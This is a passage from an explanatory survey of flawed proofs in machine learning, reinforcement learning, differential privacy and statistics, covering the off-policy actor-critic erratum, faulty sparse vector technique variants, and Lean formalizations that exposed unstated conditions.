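A policy-gradient method adjusts a policy's weights $u$ in the direction that increases expected reward. An on-policy method learns from the actions of the policy it is improving, while an off-policy method learns about one policy, $\pi$, using data from another policy, $b$, so it can reuse old data or learn from human demonstrations.

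Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, set out to maximize

$$J(u) = \sum_s d^b(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, Q(s,a),$$

where $d^b(s)$ is the share of time that $b$ spends in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. By the product rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d^b(s) \sum_a \Big[\nabla\pi(a|s)\, Q(s,a) + \pi(a|s)\, \nabla Q(s,a)\Big].$$

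The first term measures the effect of changing the action taken now, and the second measures how the changed policy affects later rewards. The second is hard to estimate from another policy's data, so Degris and colleagues dropped it. They called the remainder, $g(u)$, an approximation and gave two theorems to justify it. They stated in one that a small enough step along $g$ never lowers $J$, and in the other that $g$ is zero wherever the true gradient is zero.

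After Hamid Reza Maei noticed a problem, Degris and colleagues added an erratum limiting the theoretical results to tabular policies, which have separate weights for every state. The proof first shows that a step along $g$ improves the choice of action on average, with states weighted by $d^b$. It then applies the same inequality to the next time step, where the states have a different distribution. If several states share weights, a change that helps on average under one distribution can hurt under another. Degris and colleagues also acknowledge in the erratum that $g$ need not be the gradient of any function, so the algorithm might have no stable point to converge to.

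### The correct weighting of states

Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, derived the full gradient in a few lines. Let $G(s) = \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$. The gradient of a state's value is $G(s)$ plus the expected, discounted gradient of the next state's value. If the matrix $P$ holds the discounted probabilities of moving between states under $\pi$, the value gradients $\dot{v}$ satisfy $\dot{v} = G + P\dot{v}$, so $\dot{v} = (I-P)^{-1}G$. Therefore

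$$\nabla J = \sum_s m(s)\,G(s), \qquad m^\top = d^\top (I-P)^{-1} = d^\top + d^\top P + d^\top P^2 + \dots,$$

where the vector $d$ lists the values $d^b(s)$. The weight $m(s)$ counts how often $s$ appears in the data and also how often $\pi$ would reach $s$ from the states in the data. The approximation $g$ keeps only the first term, $d$.

This formula also explains why tabular policies are safe. If every state appears in the data, both $d^b(s)$ and $m(s)$ are positive. Each weight of a tabular policy affects only one state, so the wrong multiplier changes the size of that part of the gradient but never its sign. In a neural network, each weight affects many states, and when their contributions to the gradient have opposite signs, the multipliers determine the sign of the sum.

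Imani and colleagues built a three-state example of such a conflict. In the start state S0, action A0 leads to S1 and A1 leads to S2, and one more action ends the episode. The policy receives the same input in S1 and S2, so it must use the same action probabilities in both. The behavior policy takes A0 25% of the time, so 50% of the data comes from S0, 12.5% from S1 and 37.5% from S2. To illustrate, we can set the reward to 2 for A0 in S1, 1 for A1 in S2, and 0 otherwise. The best policy always takes A0.

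With the data weights, the pull toward A0 in the shared states is $0.125 \times 2 = 0.25$ and the pull toward A1 is $0.375 \times 1 = 0.375$, so $g$ always makes A0 less likely there. If the policy currently chooses A0 90% of the time, the correct weights are $0.125 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.575$ for S1 and $0.375 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.425$ for S2. The pulls are then 1.15 and 0.425, so the true gradient makes A0 more likely.

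The same rewards give a counterexample to the printed theorem about zeros of the gradient. If the policy chooses A0 with probability 5/12 in S0 and 1/3 in the shared states, the true gradient is zero, but $g$ still pushes the policy toward A1. In the experiment by Imani and colleagues, the approximate method started from the 90% policy and ended up always choosing A1, even with exact values for $Q$. The method with the correct gradient found the best policy.

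The correct gradient requires estimates of $m(s)$, which can vary widely. Imani and colleagues therefore include a parameter that ranges from 0, which gives the old update, to 1, which gives the full correction, and suggest that a value in between may work best.

Degris and colleagues' own experiments did not meet the tabular condition because they used continuous states and shared weights. Their algorithm still had the best final performance on all three test problems. Later users departed further from the condition. They used the approximation in deterministic policy gradients, and *Off-Policy Average Reward Actor-Critic with Deterministic Policy Search* (2023) describes how these led to DDPG and TD3, two successful algorithms that train neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, still presents the formula, correctly labeled as an approximation.

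A reader is more likely to catch the error in the 2012 paper than the one in UCT. The paper's online version has footnotes beside the affected theorems that point to the erratum, and anyone using a neural network can see that it isn't tabular. The faulty assumption about UCT was true for ordinary slot machines, and to find out that it fails inside a tree, a reader has to follow an induction whose details are in a separate report.

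### Convergence proofs in Lean

In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025), Shangtong Zhang cites the off-policy erratum as one reason to formalize the field. He adds that a peer-reviewed paper on average-reward algorithms contained only a pseudoproof of a major result, and that the second edition of a standard textbook by Vivek Borkar fixes a major gap in the first. According to Zhang, experts know of other gaps that nobody has documented.

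Zhang proved in Lean that two of the field's oldest algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning, converge with probability 1 when the data come from a single continuing run. Q-learning keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After taking action $A_t$ in state $S_t$, it updates

$$q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha_t\Big(R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a q(S_{t+1},a) - q(S_t,A_t)\Big),$$

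where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward, $\gamma$ discounts future rewards and $\alpha_t$ is the step size.

Zhang reports no error in the standard theorems about these algorithms, but he found a gap between early proofs and the algorithm people use. In those proofs, the step size can depend on how often the agent has tried a given state and action, whereas practitioners usually use one schedule for all state-action pairs. In a 2024 thesis, Mark Chevallier formalized Dvoretzky's theorem, a general convergence result, and said a formal proof for the common version of Q-learning was very close. Zhang objects that Dvoretzky's theorem applies only if the step sizes used for each state-action pair add up to infinity.

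When each state-action pair has its own counter, its step sizes can be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity if the agent keeps trying the pair. With a shared schedule of $1/t$, a pair that came up only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would get step sizes that add up to 2, and its estimate could stall at the wrong value. Under moderate assumptions this happens with probability zero, but proving that in Lean is hard. Zhang used a method that doesn't rely on Dvoretzky's theorem.

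Much of the work went into steps that a prose proof treats as obvious. One formula gives the expected update a few steps ahead by averaging over the states the process could be in by then. It is one line on paper but took roughly 1,000 lines of Lean, about a tenth of the project.

The formal theorems are also narrower than the informal ones. They cover finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy for collecting data, and step sizes $1/(t+2)^\nu$ with $\nu$ strictly between 2/3 and 1. The lower limit of 2/3 comes from Zhang's method, and informal proofs cover smaller values of $\nu$. Zhang expects the technical conditions that informal proofs skip, such as measurability, to hold when the state and action spaces are finite. When they are infinite, he thinks there is a good chance that published results need extra assumptions.

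## Privacy guarantees that failed: the sparse vector technique

Users of a privacy algorithm depend on its proof, because running the algorithm doesn't show whether its output gives away something about one person. With Adam or a tree search, anyone can run the algorithm and see how well it works.

Most such proofs aim to establish a property called differential privacy. Two databases are neighbors if they differ in one person's record. A randomized algorithm $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

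$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for all neighbors $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of outputs. When $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. The inequality also means that an output which is impossible on one database must be impossible on its neighbors.

Algorithms usually achieve this by adding random noise. Laplace noise of scale $b$ has a density proportional to $e^{-|x|/b}$, so shifting it by 1 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{1/b}$. If one record changes a count by at most 1, noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ makes the count $\varepsilon$-differentially private. But privacy losses add up, so the guarantee weakens to $1{,}000\varepsilon$ for a thousand counts published this way.

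The sparse vector technique avoids most of that cost when an analyst only needs to know which answers exceed a threshold, and few of them do. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, give the following version for queries whose answers differ by at most 1 between neighbors:

1. Add Laplace noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$ to the threshold.
2. Add fresh Laplace noise of scale $4c/\varepsilon$ to the answer of each query, where $c$ is the number of "above" results allowed.
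3. Report only whether each noisy answer is above or below the noisy threshold.
4. Stop after $c$ "above" results.

"Below" results add nothing to the privacy loss, however many there are. Raising the threshold noise by 1 in the run on $D'$ changes its probability density by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. No answer rises by more than 1 between $D$ and $D'$, so with the same query noise, every answer that was below the threshold stays below it. Each "above" result does add to the loss, because the answer may fall by 1 while the threshold rises by 1. Its query noise may then have to be 2 larger to keep it above the threshold, which changes the density by a further factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2c}$. With at most $c$ such results, the total factor is at most $e^{\varepsilon/2} \times e^{\varepsilon/2} = e^{\varepsilon}$.

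### Two sound versions out of six

Lyu and colleagues compared this version with five earlier ones. One came from a 2014 textbook by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, and another from Roth's 2011 lecture notes. The other three came from papers by Lee and Clifton (2014), Stoddard and colleagues (2014) and Chen and colleagues (2015), who used the technique to mine or publish data. All six were presented as $\varepsilon$-differentially private.

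| Version | Difference from the steps above | Actual guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | – | $\varepsilon$ |
| Dwork and Roth's textbook | Redraws the threshold noise after each "above", at $c$ times the scale | $\varepsilon$ |
| Roth's lecture notes | Reports the noisy answer instead of "above"; half the query noise | None |
| Lee and Clifton | Query noise does not grow with $c$ | $\frac{1+6c}{4}\varepsilon$ |
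| Stoddard and colleagues | No query noise; no limit on "above" results | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Query noise does not grow with $c$; no limit on "above" results | None |

The guarantee that Lee and Clifton's algorithm does satisfy can be very weak. They searched for the $c$ most frequent combinations of items in a data set, with $c$ between 50 and 400. Adding a person never lowers a combination's count, which improves the guarantee to $\frac{1+3c}{4}\varepsilon$. With $c = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is still about 3.8, so one person's record could make a result up to 44 times as likely, instead of the claimed 1.1 times.

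In all four failed versions, as with the encryption scheme OCB2, the guarantee was false as well as the proof. One reason is that designers have an incentive to remove as much noise as their proof seems to allow, and a faulty proof lets them remove noise that the guarantee needs. The incentive exists because noise makes results less accurate. On one data set, with $c = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the items selected by the textbook version were on average only about 30% as frequent as the true top 50.

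The errors had different consequences. The version in Roth's notes came from earlier theoretical papers, and Lyu and colleagues consider the error there "arguably not critical" because correcting it leaves the main results intact. The three papers from 2014 and 2015 aimed for better accuracy at a given level of privacy, but their accuracy would be much worse with a correct version, so Lyu and colleagues call their results invalid.

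### An output that only one database can produce

The version by Stoddard and colleagues adds no noise to the query answers, and two queries are enough to show that it isn't differentially private. Suppose the threshold is 0 plus noise $\rho$, and the queries return 0 and 1 on one database and 1 and 0 on its neighbor. The output "below, above" occurs on the first database whenever $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, but it can't occur on the neighbor, because $\rho$ would have to be both greater than 1 and at most 0. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore unbounded, which violates $\varepsilon$-differential privacy for every finite $\varepsilon$.

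On the first database, this output requires $0 < \rho$ and $1 \geq \rho$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise falls between 0 and 1 with probability $\frac{1}{2}(1 - e^{-1/2})$, or about 20%. On the neighboring database, the same output requires $1 < \rho$ and $0 \geq \rho$, which is impossible. The definition would require $0.20 \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times 0$, and no finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies that. Anyone who sees "below, above" can rule out the neighboring database.

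To find the faulty step, let $p(z)$ be the density of the threshold noise. Given noise $z$, let $f(z)$ be the probability that the "below" results occur and $g(z)$ the probability that the "above" results occur. The probability of the whole output is $\int p f g\,dz$. According to Lyu and colleagues, the proof bounds the two kinds of result separately, by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/2}$ each, and multiplies the bounds. This assumes that

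$$\int p(z)f(z)g(z)\,dz = \int p(z)f(z)\,dz \int p(z)g(z)\,dz,$$

as though the "below" and "above" results were independent. They aren't, since the same noisy threshold decides both.

The numbers for the two queries show how convincing the mistake can be:

| Probability ($\varepsilon = 1$) | First database | Neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| First query "below" | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Second query "above" | 0.70 | 0.50 |
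| Product of the two | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Both together, correctly calculated | 0.20 | 0 |

Each of the first two rows satisfies its bound of $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$, and the products differ by a factor of 2.3, within the claimed $e \approx 2.72$. But the proof bounds the "below" results by raising the threshold by 1 and the "above" results by lowering it by 1. A valid proof has to shift the threshold the same way for both, which means it needs noise on the answers to bound the "above" results.

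The proofs by Lee and Clifton and by Chen and colleagues contain roughly the same step. Chen and colleagues noticed that Lee and Clifton's argument did not need the limit on "above" results, so they dropped it. Stoddard and colleagues dropped the query noise as well, probably because the bound on "below" results never uses it. Both removals were consistent with the faulty argument, even though the safeguards were necessary.

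Roth's lecture notes contain a different mistake. When the algorithm reports a noisy answer that beat the threshold, it also reveals that the noisy threshold was no higher than that answer, and the proof omits this condition. Suppose 21 queries return 0 on one database and 1 on its neighbor, and a final query returns 1 on the first and 0 on the neighbor. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $c = 1$, 21 "below" results followed by a noisy answer of 0 are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely on the first database. Each additional "below" query multiplies this ratio by $e^{1/2}$, so the ratio has no upper limit.

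### A refutation with its own error

The first paper to report errors in some of these versions was *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015), by Chen and Machanavajjhala, who had also co-written the paper with Stoddard. They argued that a general form of the three data-mining versions has no finite privacy guarantee. They claimed that in their counterexample, which used $2t$ queries, the output was at least $\kappa^t/2$ times as likely on one database as on its neighbor, for some $\kappa > 1$. This factor would grow without limit as $t$ increases.

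However, $\kappa$ depends on $t$. It is the smallest value of a ratio over an interval of threshold noise. The interval widens as $t$ grows, which pushes $\kappa$ toward 1, so the argument doesn't show that $\kappa^t$ becomes large. Lyu and colleagues noticed the problem only when they found that the same reasoning would "prove" that their own, correct version isn't private.

The conclusion that the version by Chen and colleagues is not private was still true. Lyu and colleagues proved it using $2m$ queries that all return 0 on one database. On a neighboring database, the first $m$ return 1 and the last $m$ return −1. An output of $m$ "below" results followed by $m$ "above" results is at least $e^{m\varepsilon/2}$ times as likely on the first database as on its neighbor.

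### Pairing two runs in a proof assistant

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings*, produced a machine-checked proof for the core of the technique, the case $c = 1$. They thank Roth for challenging them to do it. Existing verification tools could only add up the privacy loss from each query, so their bound grew with the number of queries. The team had long believed that their own methods couldn't handle the technique either.

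They solved this by imagining the algorithm running on two neighboring databases side by side and pairing each random draw in one run with a draw in the other, which is called a coupling. Some pairings add to the privacy loss. The goal is to show, for every $i$, that if the first run reports query $i$ as the first one above the threshold, the second run does too.

- The proof pairs the thresholds so that the second is exactly 1 higher, at a cost of $\varepsilon/2$.
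- For queries before $i$, both runs use the same noise, which costs nothing. The answers differ by at most 1, so if the first run stays below its threshold, the second does as well.
- At query $i$, the proof pairs the noisy answers so that the second is exactly 1 higher, for another $\varepsilon/2$. If the first answer reaches its threshold, so does the second.

The total privacy loss is $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of queries. Barthe and colleagues extended a logic for comparing two programs with a few rules for pairing their random draws, and wrote the proof in an experimental branch of the proof assistant EasyCrypt. Running the algorithm $c$ times, each with a privacy budget of $\varepsilon/c$, gives the textbook version. Their proof therefore doesn't cover the more accurate version by Lyu and colleagues, which draws the threshold noise only once.

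A coupling also makes the mistake in Roth's lecture notes easy to see. If the algorithm returns the noisy answer itself, the noisy answers in the two runs must be equal, but the proof has already made them differ by 1. Adding fresh noise to the returned answer fixes this, with a total privacy loss of $2\varepsilon$. Lyu and colleagues include a similar option in their general version, and *Continual Release of Densest Subgraphs* (2025) relies on it to publish statistics about a changing network.

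Later projects extended the proof and automated much of it. *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016) covers an analyst who chooses each query after seeing earlier results. *Synthesizing Coupling Proofs of Differential Privacy* (2017) describes how to construct the pairings automatically. The tool in *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) requires a programmer to supply two short annotations and one condition that holds throughout the loop. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) includes a Lean proof for queries fixed in advance.

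### Searching for violations automatically

When a proof tool fails on an algorithm, the algorithm may be wrong or the proof may just be hard to find. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first program that searches for counterexamples. The program tries short, simple pairs of inputs, such as five answers of 1 against five answers of 2, and runs the algorithm 100,000 times on each input to find an output that looks suspiciously more common for one than the other. It then runs the algorithm another 500,000 times on each input to test whether the ratio of that output's probabilities exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$. The fresh runs are needed because the program picked the most extreme result out of many, and some would look extreme by chance.

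The program rejected all four faulty versions of the sparse vector technique, and each test took between 2 and 23 seconds. It also came close to the true size of the violation. For Lee and Clifton's version with $c = 1$ and a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 0.7, the actual value is 1.225, and the program found violations up to about 1.1.

Such a search can show that an algorithm is not private, but finding no violation is only weak evidence that it is. If an algorithm published someone's record once in a billion runs, half a million runs would almost certainly miss it. The version in Roth's notes was the hardest of the four to reject because its violations are rare. *CheckDP* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) avoids sampling by analyzing the program's code. It returns either a proof of privacy or an exact counterexample, and on the paper's benchmarks it did so within 70 seconds and was always right.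 *Monitoring Violations of Differential Privacy over Time* (2025) adapts statistical testing to deployed software, where an update can break an algorithm's privacy.

### Privacy proofs found wrong since 2025

Researchers still publish false privacy guarantees. In 2024, Ji and Li introduced a noise method called R1SMG and claimed that its error was an order of magnitude lower than that of Gaussian noise, the usual choice for data with many dimensions. In *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026), Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou found a bug in the proof and calculated that R1SMG is substantially less private than Gaussian noise. They also proved that as the number of dimensions grows, no method of adding noise can beat the Gaussian at typical privacy levels, so the claim cannot be repaired in high dimensions.

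An AI system found another error. In *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I*, Kulkarni (2026) asked a group of AI agents to improve an algorithm that Gopi and colleagues published in 2020. The algorithm releases as many items as possible from users' data, such as words they typed, without exposing any one user. Each user adds weight to items in a shared tally. The algorithm then adds noise to the tally and publishes the items whose weight passes a threshold. The noise is enough to protect users only if one user can move the tally by a distance of at most 1.

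Gopi and colleagues claimed this for two rules for assigning the weights. For one of them, the agents built a counterexample with three items. The proof had treated a matrix of derivatives as block diagonal, which would mean that changes in one group of items never affect another. The matrix is actually block lower triangular, and it can stretch a difference beyond 1 once any item reaches its maximum weight. A statistical audit confirmed that the code breaks its guarantee. The other rule is private, but the faulty one had performed better in experiments. Kulkarni reports that a single attempt by the AI did not reliably find such flaws, and that the final results took more than ten rounds of review and revision.

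A third error affected the training of neural networks. To limit each person's influence, the standard private method shrinks ("clips") any example's gradient longer than a limit $C$, averages the gradients over the batch, and adds noise. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) examines a published variant that divides by the batch size before clipping. In a batch of 100, one example can move the correct average by at most $C/100$, but a large enough gradient can move the variant's result by $C$. An audit showed that the variant was far less private than claimed at every setting tested.

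*DPrivBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge privacy claims, includes mistakes taken from the literature. It also lists common reasons such claims fail, such as treating the number of records as public even though adding or removing a person changes it.

Some authors now publish a formal proof with the algorithm. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026) comes with Lean proofs of both main theorems, which cover privacy and expected error. *Polynomial-Time Differentially Private Synthetic Graph Release with Nearly-Linear Additive Error* (2026) has a single Lean theorem that covers the privacy, accuracy and running time of its method for releasing private graphs. The theorem assumes that the computer can draw exact samples of Gaussian and Laplace noise.

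## What formalization found in learning theory and statistics

Authors who write a Lean proof alongside the paper can fix errors before publication. Formalizing a published result shows what the printed version left out. Three projects have formalized published results in learning theory and statistics, two using textbooks and one using recent research papers.

### Learning a threshold from examples

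Textbooks on learning theory often begin with an algorithm that learns a rectangle from labeled points. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) contains a Lean proof for the one-dimensional version, which learns a decision stump. A decision stump is a classifier that assigns the label 1 to every number up to some threshold and 0 to every larger number.

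Suppose that people have a disease exactly when the level of some protein in their blood is at most $t$. A scientist doesn't know $t$, but she knows the levels of $n$ randomly chosen patients and which of them are ill. She sets her own threshold $\hat t$ to the highest level among the ill patients, or to 0 if none is ill. Her error is the probability that $\hat t$ gives a new patient the wrong label. According to the theorem, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

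$$n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Data from 29 patients is enough to keep the error at or below 10% with 95% probability. The theorem is supposed to hold for every distribution of protein levels. Learning theorists call a set of classifiers with such a guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable.

The usual proof has five steps:

1. The threshold $\hat t$ never exceeds $t$, so the only patients it mislabels are those with levels above $\hat t$ and up to $t$.
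2. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of people are ill, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ whatever the sample.
3. Otherwise, choose $\theta$ so that a random patient's level falls in the interval $[\theta, t]$ with probability exactly $\varepsilon$.
4. If any of the $n$ patients falls in this interval, then $\hat t \geq \theta$. All mislabeled patients then lie in the interval too, so the error is at most $\varepsilon$.
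5. The probability that all $n$ patients miss the interval is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $\delta$ for the required $n$.

The third step can fail when a single level has positive probability, which happens whenever a laboratory rounds its measurements. In the counterexample by Tassarotti and colleagues, the level is 0 or 1 with equal probability, with $t = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. An interval that ends at 0.5 either contains 0 or doesn't, so its probability is 0.5 or 0, never 0.25.

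The repair defines $\theta$ as the supremum, or least upper bound, of all $d$ for which $[d, t]$ has probability at least $\varepsilon$. Then $[\theta, t]$ has probability at least $\varepsilon$, and the interval without $\theta$ has probability at most $\varepsilon$. The fourth step needs only the second inequality, and the fifth needs only the first. In the counterexample, $\theta$ is 0 and the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.

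Proving these two inequalities was the hardest part of the formalization. For the first, the Lean proof takes points that increase toward $\theta$, where the interval from each point to $t$ has probability at least $\varepsilon$. These intervals shrink to their intersection, $[\theta, t]$, so their probabilities converge to the probability of $[\theta, t]$, which is therefore also at least $\varepsilon$.

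Two of the three textbooks that Tassarotti and colleagues consulted, one by Kearns and Vazirani and one by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, tell the reader to pick a region with exactly the right probability. The third, by Mohri and others, defines $\theta$ correctly but says only that it is "not hard to see" that the definition works. The errata for Mohri's book had already pointed out the flaw in Kearns and Vazirani. Van Erven, a lecturer, also caught the problem without a proof assistant and lists it for the book by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David in *Errata Relevant to Machine Learning Theory Course for 'Understanding Machine Learning'* (2021). All three books later derive the result correctly from more general theorems, so the theorem is true despite the gap in the earlier proof.

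The Lean proof did not prevent an error in the paper's printed version of the theorem, where the required $n$ is smaller by 1. That version is false. It would allow 28 patients in the example above. If levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $t = 1$, the error is at most 10% only when some patient's level is at least 0.9. With 28 patients, the probability of that is $1 - 0.9^{28}$, or 94.8%, just short of 95%. The theorem in Lean is correct because its $n$ stands for a list of $n+1$ patients.

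### Events that need a probability

The prose proof also never shows that the probability in the theorem exists. A distribution on the real line generally assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, so a complete proof has to show that the set of samples leading to an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is measurable.

Tassarotti and colleagues did this by showing that two functions are measurable, meaning that the preimage of every measurable set is measurable. One maps a sample to its threshold $\hat t$, and the other maps a threshold to its error. The proofs are mostly routine, but measurability accounts for about a quarter of the formalization.

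Part of the difficulty came from the textbook definition of a learning algorithm as something that returns a classifier. A classifier is a function, and there is no general way to choose the measurable sets of functions so that applying a function to a point is measurable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention that the theory requires such a choice, but textbook examples seldom make one. Tassarotti and colleagues avoided the problem by having the algorithm return the number $\hat t$ instead.

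The measurability proofs for decision stumps revealed no error. However, many important results in statistical learning theory fail without measurability assumptions, so a proof that doesn't address measurability may be missing a hypothesis.

### Four results and their unstated conditions

Coretto formalized five classical statistical results that nobody doubted. He aimed to link each condition to the step that uses it and to check whether the cited textbooks and papers state that condition. In four of the five cases, this exposed choices that the short version of the proof leaves open.

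- The maximum likelihood estimate is the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable, and with enough data it approaches the true value. For the proof to work, the true value must beat all distant values by a fixed margin. Beating each of them separately is not enough. With a criterion like $-\theta^2/(1+\theta^4)$, the best value is 0, but very large values come arbitrarily close to it, so a tiny disturbance could send the estimate toward infinity.
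- Many proofs about likelihood differentiate inside an integral "under suitable regularity conditions". Take the density that equals $1/\theta$ between 0 and $\theta$. Its integral is always 1, so the derivative of the integral is 0. Differentiating first gives $-1/\theta^2$ on an interval of length $\theta$, which integrates to $-1/\theta$.
- The delta method approximates a statistic by its derivative with respect to the data's distribution. A derivative that works along every straight line is not enough. Coretto's example is a function of two numbers that equals 1 when $b = a^2$ and $a \neq 0$, and 0 otherwise. Each line through the origin meets this curve at most once more, so the derivative at the origin is 0 in every direction. But along the curve the function is always 1, however close to the origin.
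- The LASSO is a regression method for data with more variables than observations. Its error bound is $3\lambda\sqrt{s}/\kappa$ or $3\lambda\sqrt{s}/\kappa^2$, depending on whether a condition on the data contains $\kappa$ or $\kappa^2$. If $\kappa = 0.1$, combining the condition with $\kappa^2$ and the bound with $\kappa$ makes the bound ten times too small.

Across all five cases, Coretto counts 32 conditions with mathematical content, plus three that come only from the way Lean encodes the results. Of the 32, the sources state 22, explicitly or in effect, and presuppose nine. The remaining one has no basis in the sources. Four of the ten unstated conditions appear only in notes and have no counterpart in the checked code, so Lean did not force them to be made explicit.

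### A law of large numbers at a random point

The one condition without a source comes from the proof that the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately normally distributed. Let $\ell(x;\theta)$ be the logarithm of the density, $\theta_0$ the true parameter and $\hat\theta_n$ the estimate from $n$ observations. Write $H_n(\theta)$ for the average of the second derivatives $\ell''(X_i;\theta)$ over the sample. The derivative of the total log-likelihood is zero at $\hat\theta_n$, and expanding it around $\theta_0$ gives

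$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_n-\theta_0) = -\frac{n^{-1/2}\sum_i \ell'(X_i;\theta_0)}{H_n(\tilde\theta_n)},$$

where $\tilde\theta_n$ is some point between $\hat\theta_n$ and $\theta_0$. The numerator is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. If the denominator converges to a nonzero constant, the whole fraction is approximately normal too, and the short version of the proof says that the denominator converges "by the law of large numbers".

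That law covers an average at a fixed parameter value, but $\tilde\theta_n$ depends on the sample and changes as $n$ grows. For each fixed $\theta$ the average converges with probability 1, but it may converge more and more slowly as $\theta$ approaches $\theta_0$. For every $n$, $\tilde\theta_n$ may therefore be a value where the average is still far from its limit.

Convergence at each fixed point cannot justify the step. For example, let $f_n(\theta)$ be 1 when $\theta = 1/n$ and 0 otherwise. At any fixed $\theta$, $f_n(\theta)$ equals 1 for at most one $n$, so it converges to 0. But the points $a_n = 1/n$ also converge to 0, and $f_n(a_n)$ is 1 for every $n$. Coretto proved in Lean that such a sequence of functions exists.

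The standard repair requires the averages $f_n$ to converge uniformly near $\theta_0$, which means that the largest gap between $f_n$ and its limit $f$ in that neighborhood goes to zero. Then

$$|f_n(\tilde\theta_n) - f(\theta_0)| \leq |f_n(\tilde\theta_n) - f(\tilde\theta_n)| + |f(\tilde\theta_n) - f(\theta_0)|.$$

The first term on the right vanishes by uniform convergence. The second vanishes if $f$ is continuous and $\tilde\theta_n$ approaches $\theta_0$.

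Experts have known this repair for decades. One of the textbooks Coretto checked proves a suitable uniform law, and a 1994 handbook chapter by Newey and McFadden states the required lemma. Another textbook, by van der Vaart, handles the intermediate point separately in its full proof. Coretto could not find a statement in any of them that the ordinary law of large numbers doesn't cover a random point. The gap is real, but it affects one step in a shortened argument, and none of the conclusions in the sources is false.

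Coretto warns that the five cases are not a representative sample, because they were chosen to illustrate particular mechanisms. AI tools also drafted the classification of the conditions, which Coretto then checked against the sources. One gap in 32 conditions is therefore not an estimate of the error rate in statistics. The most frequent issue in the five cases was the order of quantifiers, such as whether the same bound must hold for all parameters or each parameter can have its own. The two theorems about Adam that seemed to contradict each other also differed in the order of their quantifiers.

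Coretto reviews two independent formalizations of textbook statistics that had similar results. Wei, Zheng, Fang and Lu formalized five main theorems from van der Vaart's textbook and traced every hypothesis to a page of the book. For one theorem, two hypotheses appear only in the opening sentence of the proof, so the printed theorem covers more cases than the proof. The other project found that an error bound in a textbook by Martin Wainwright needs certain quantities to have finite averages and a certain set to be nonempty.

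### Authors checking their own papers

All of these textbook results had many readers before anyone formalized them. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) introduces a tool that authors can use on their own papers, and its developers tried it on three of theirs.

The tool first reviews a paper in prose. One AI agent lists every definition, assumption and result, and records their dependencies. A second agent examines each item and may call a result wrong only if it finds a counterexample that fits the paper's assumptions. If the only counterexamples are trivial cases that any reader would exclude, it adds a condition instead. A third agent proposes repairs, and a separate reviewer checks them. The authors decide on any change that would substantively alter a main result. Other agents then write the revised statements and proofs in Lean.

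| Paper | Results | Needed revision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment effects in extreme events | 7 | 5 | All 7 proved in Lean after repairs |
| Neural causal models | 29 | 15 | 20 proved, 2 refuted beyond repair |
| Optimal transport | 12 | 0 | All 12 proved as printed |

Neither of the two refuted results was a main result of its paper. *PaperFormalizer* does not explain why the other seven results in the neural causal models paper were neither proved nor refuted. The only paper it describes in detail is the one on extreme events.

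### A formula that doubles the true effect

*Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data* (Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis, NeurIPS 2025) is about how much a policy helps in rare disasters. In its hurricane example, $D$ records whether a region has invested in infrastructure, $Y$ is the region's economic loss and $X$ describes its location. The vector $U$ holds the wind speed, rainfall and storm surge, and its size $\|U\|$ measures the storm's severity. Each region has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the investment and $Y(0)$ without it, and the data show only one of them.

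Losses can grow without limit as storms get worse, so the paper divides the effect by a power of the severity:

$$\theta = \lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Y(1)-Y(0)}{t^{\alpha}} \,\middle|\, \|U\| > t\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how fast losses grow with severity, and $\beta$ measures how rare severe storms are. The probability that $\|U\|$ exceeds $t$ falls roughly like $t^{-\beta}$.

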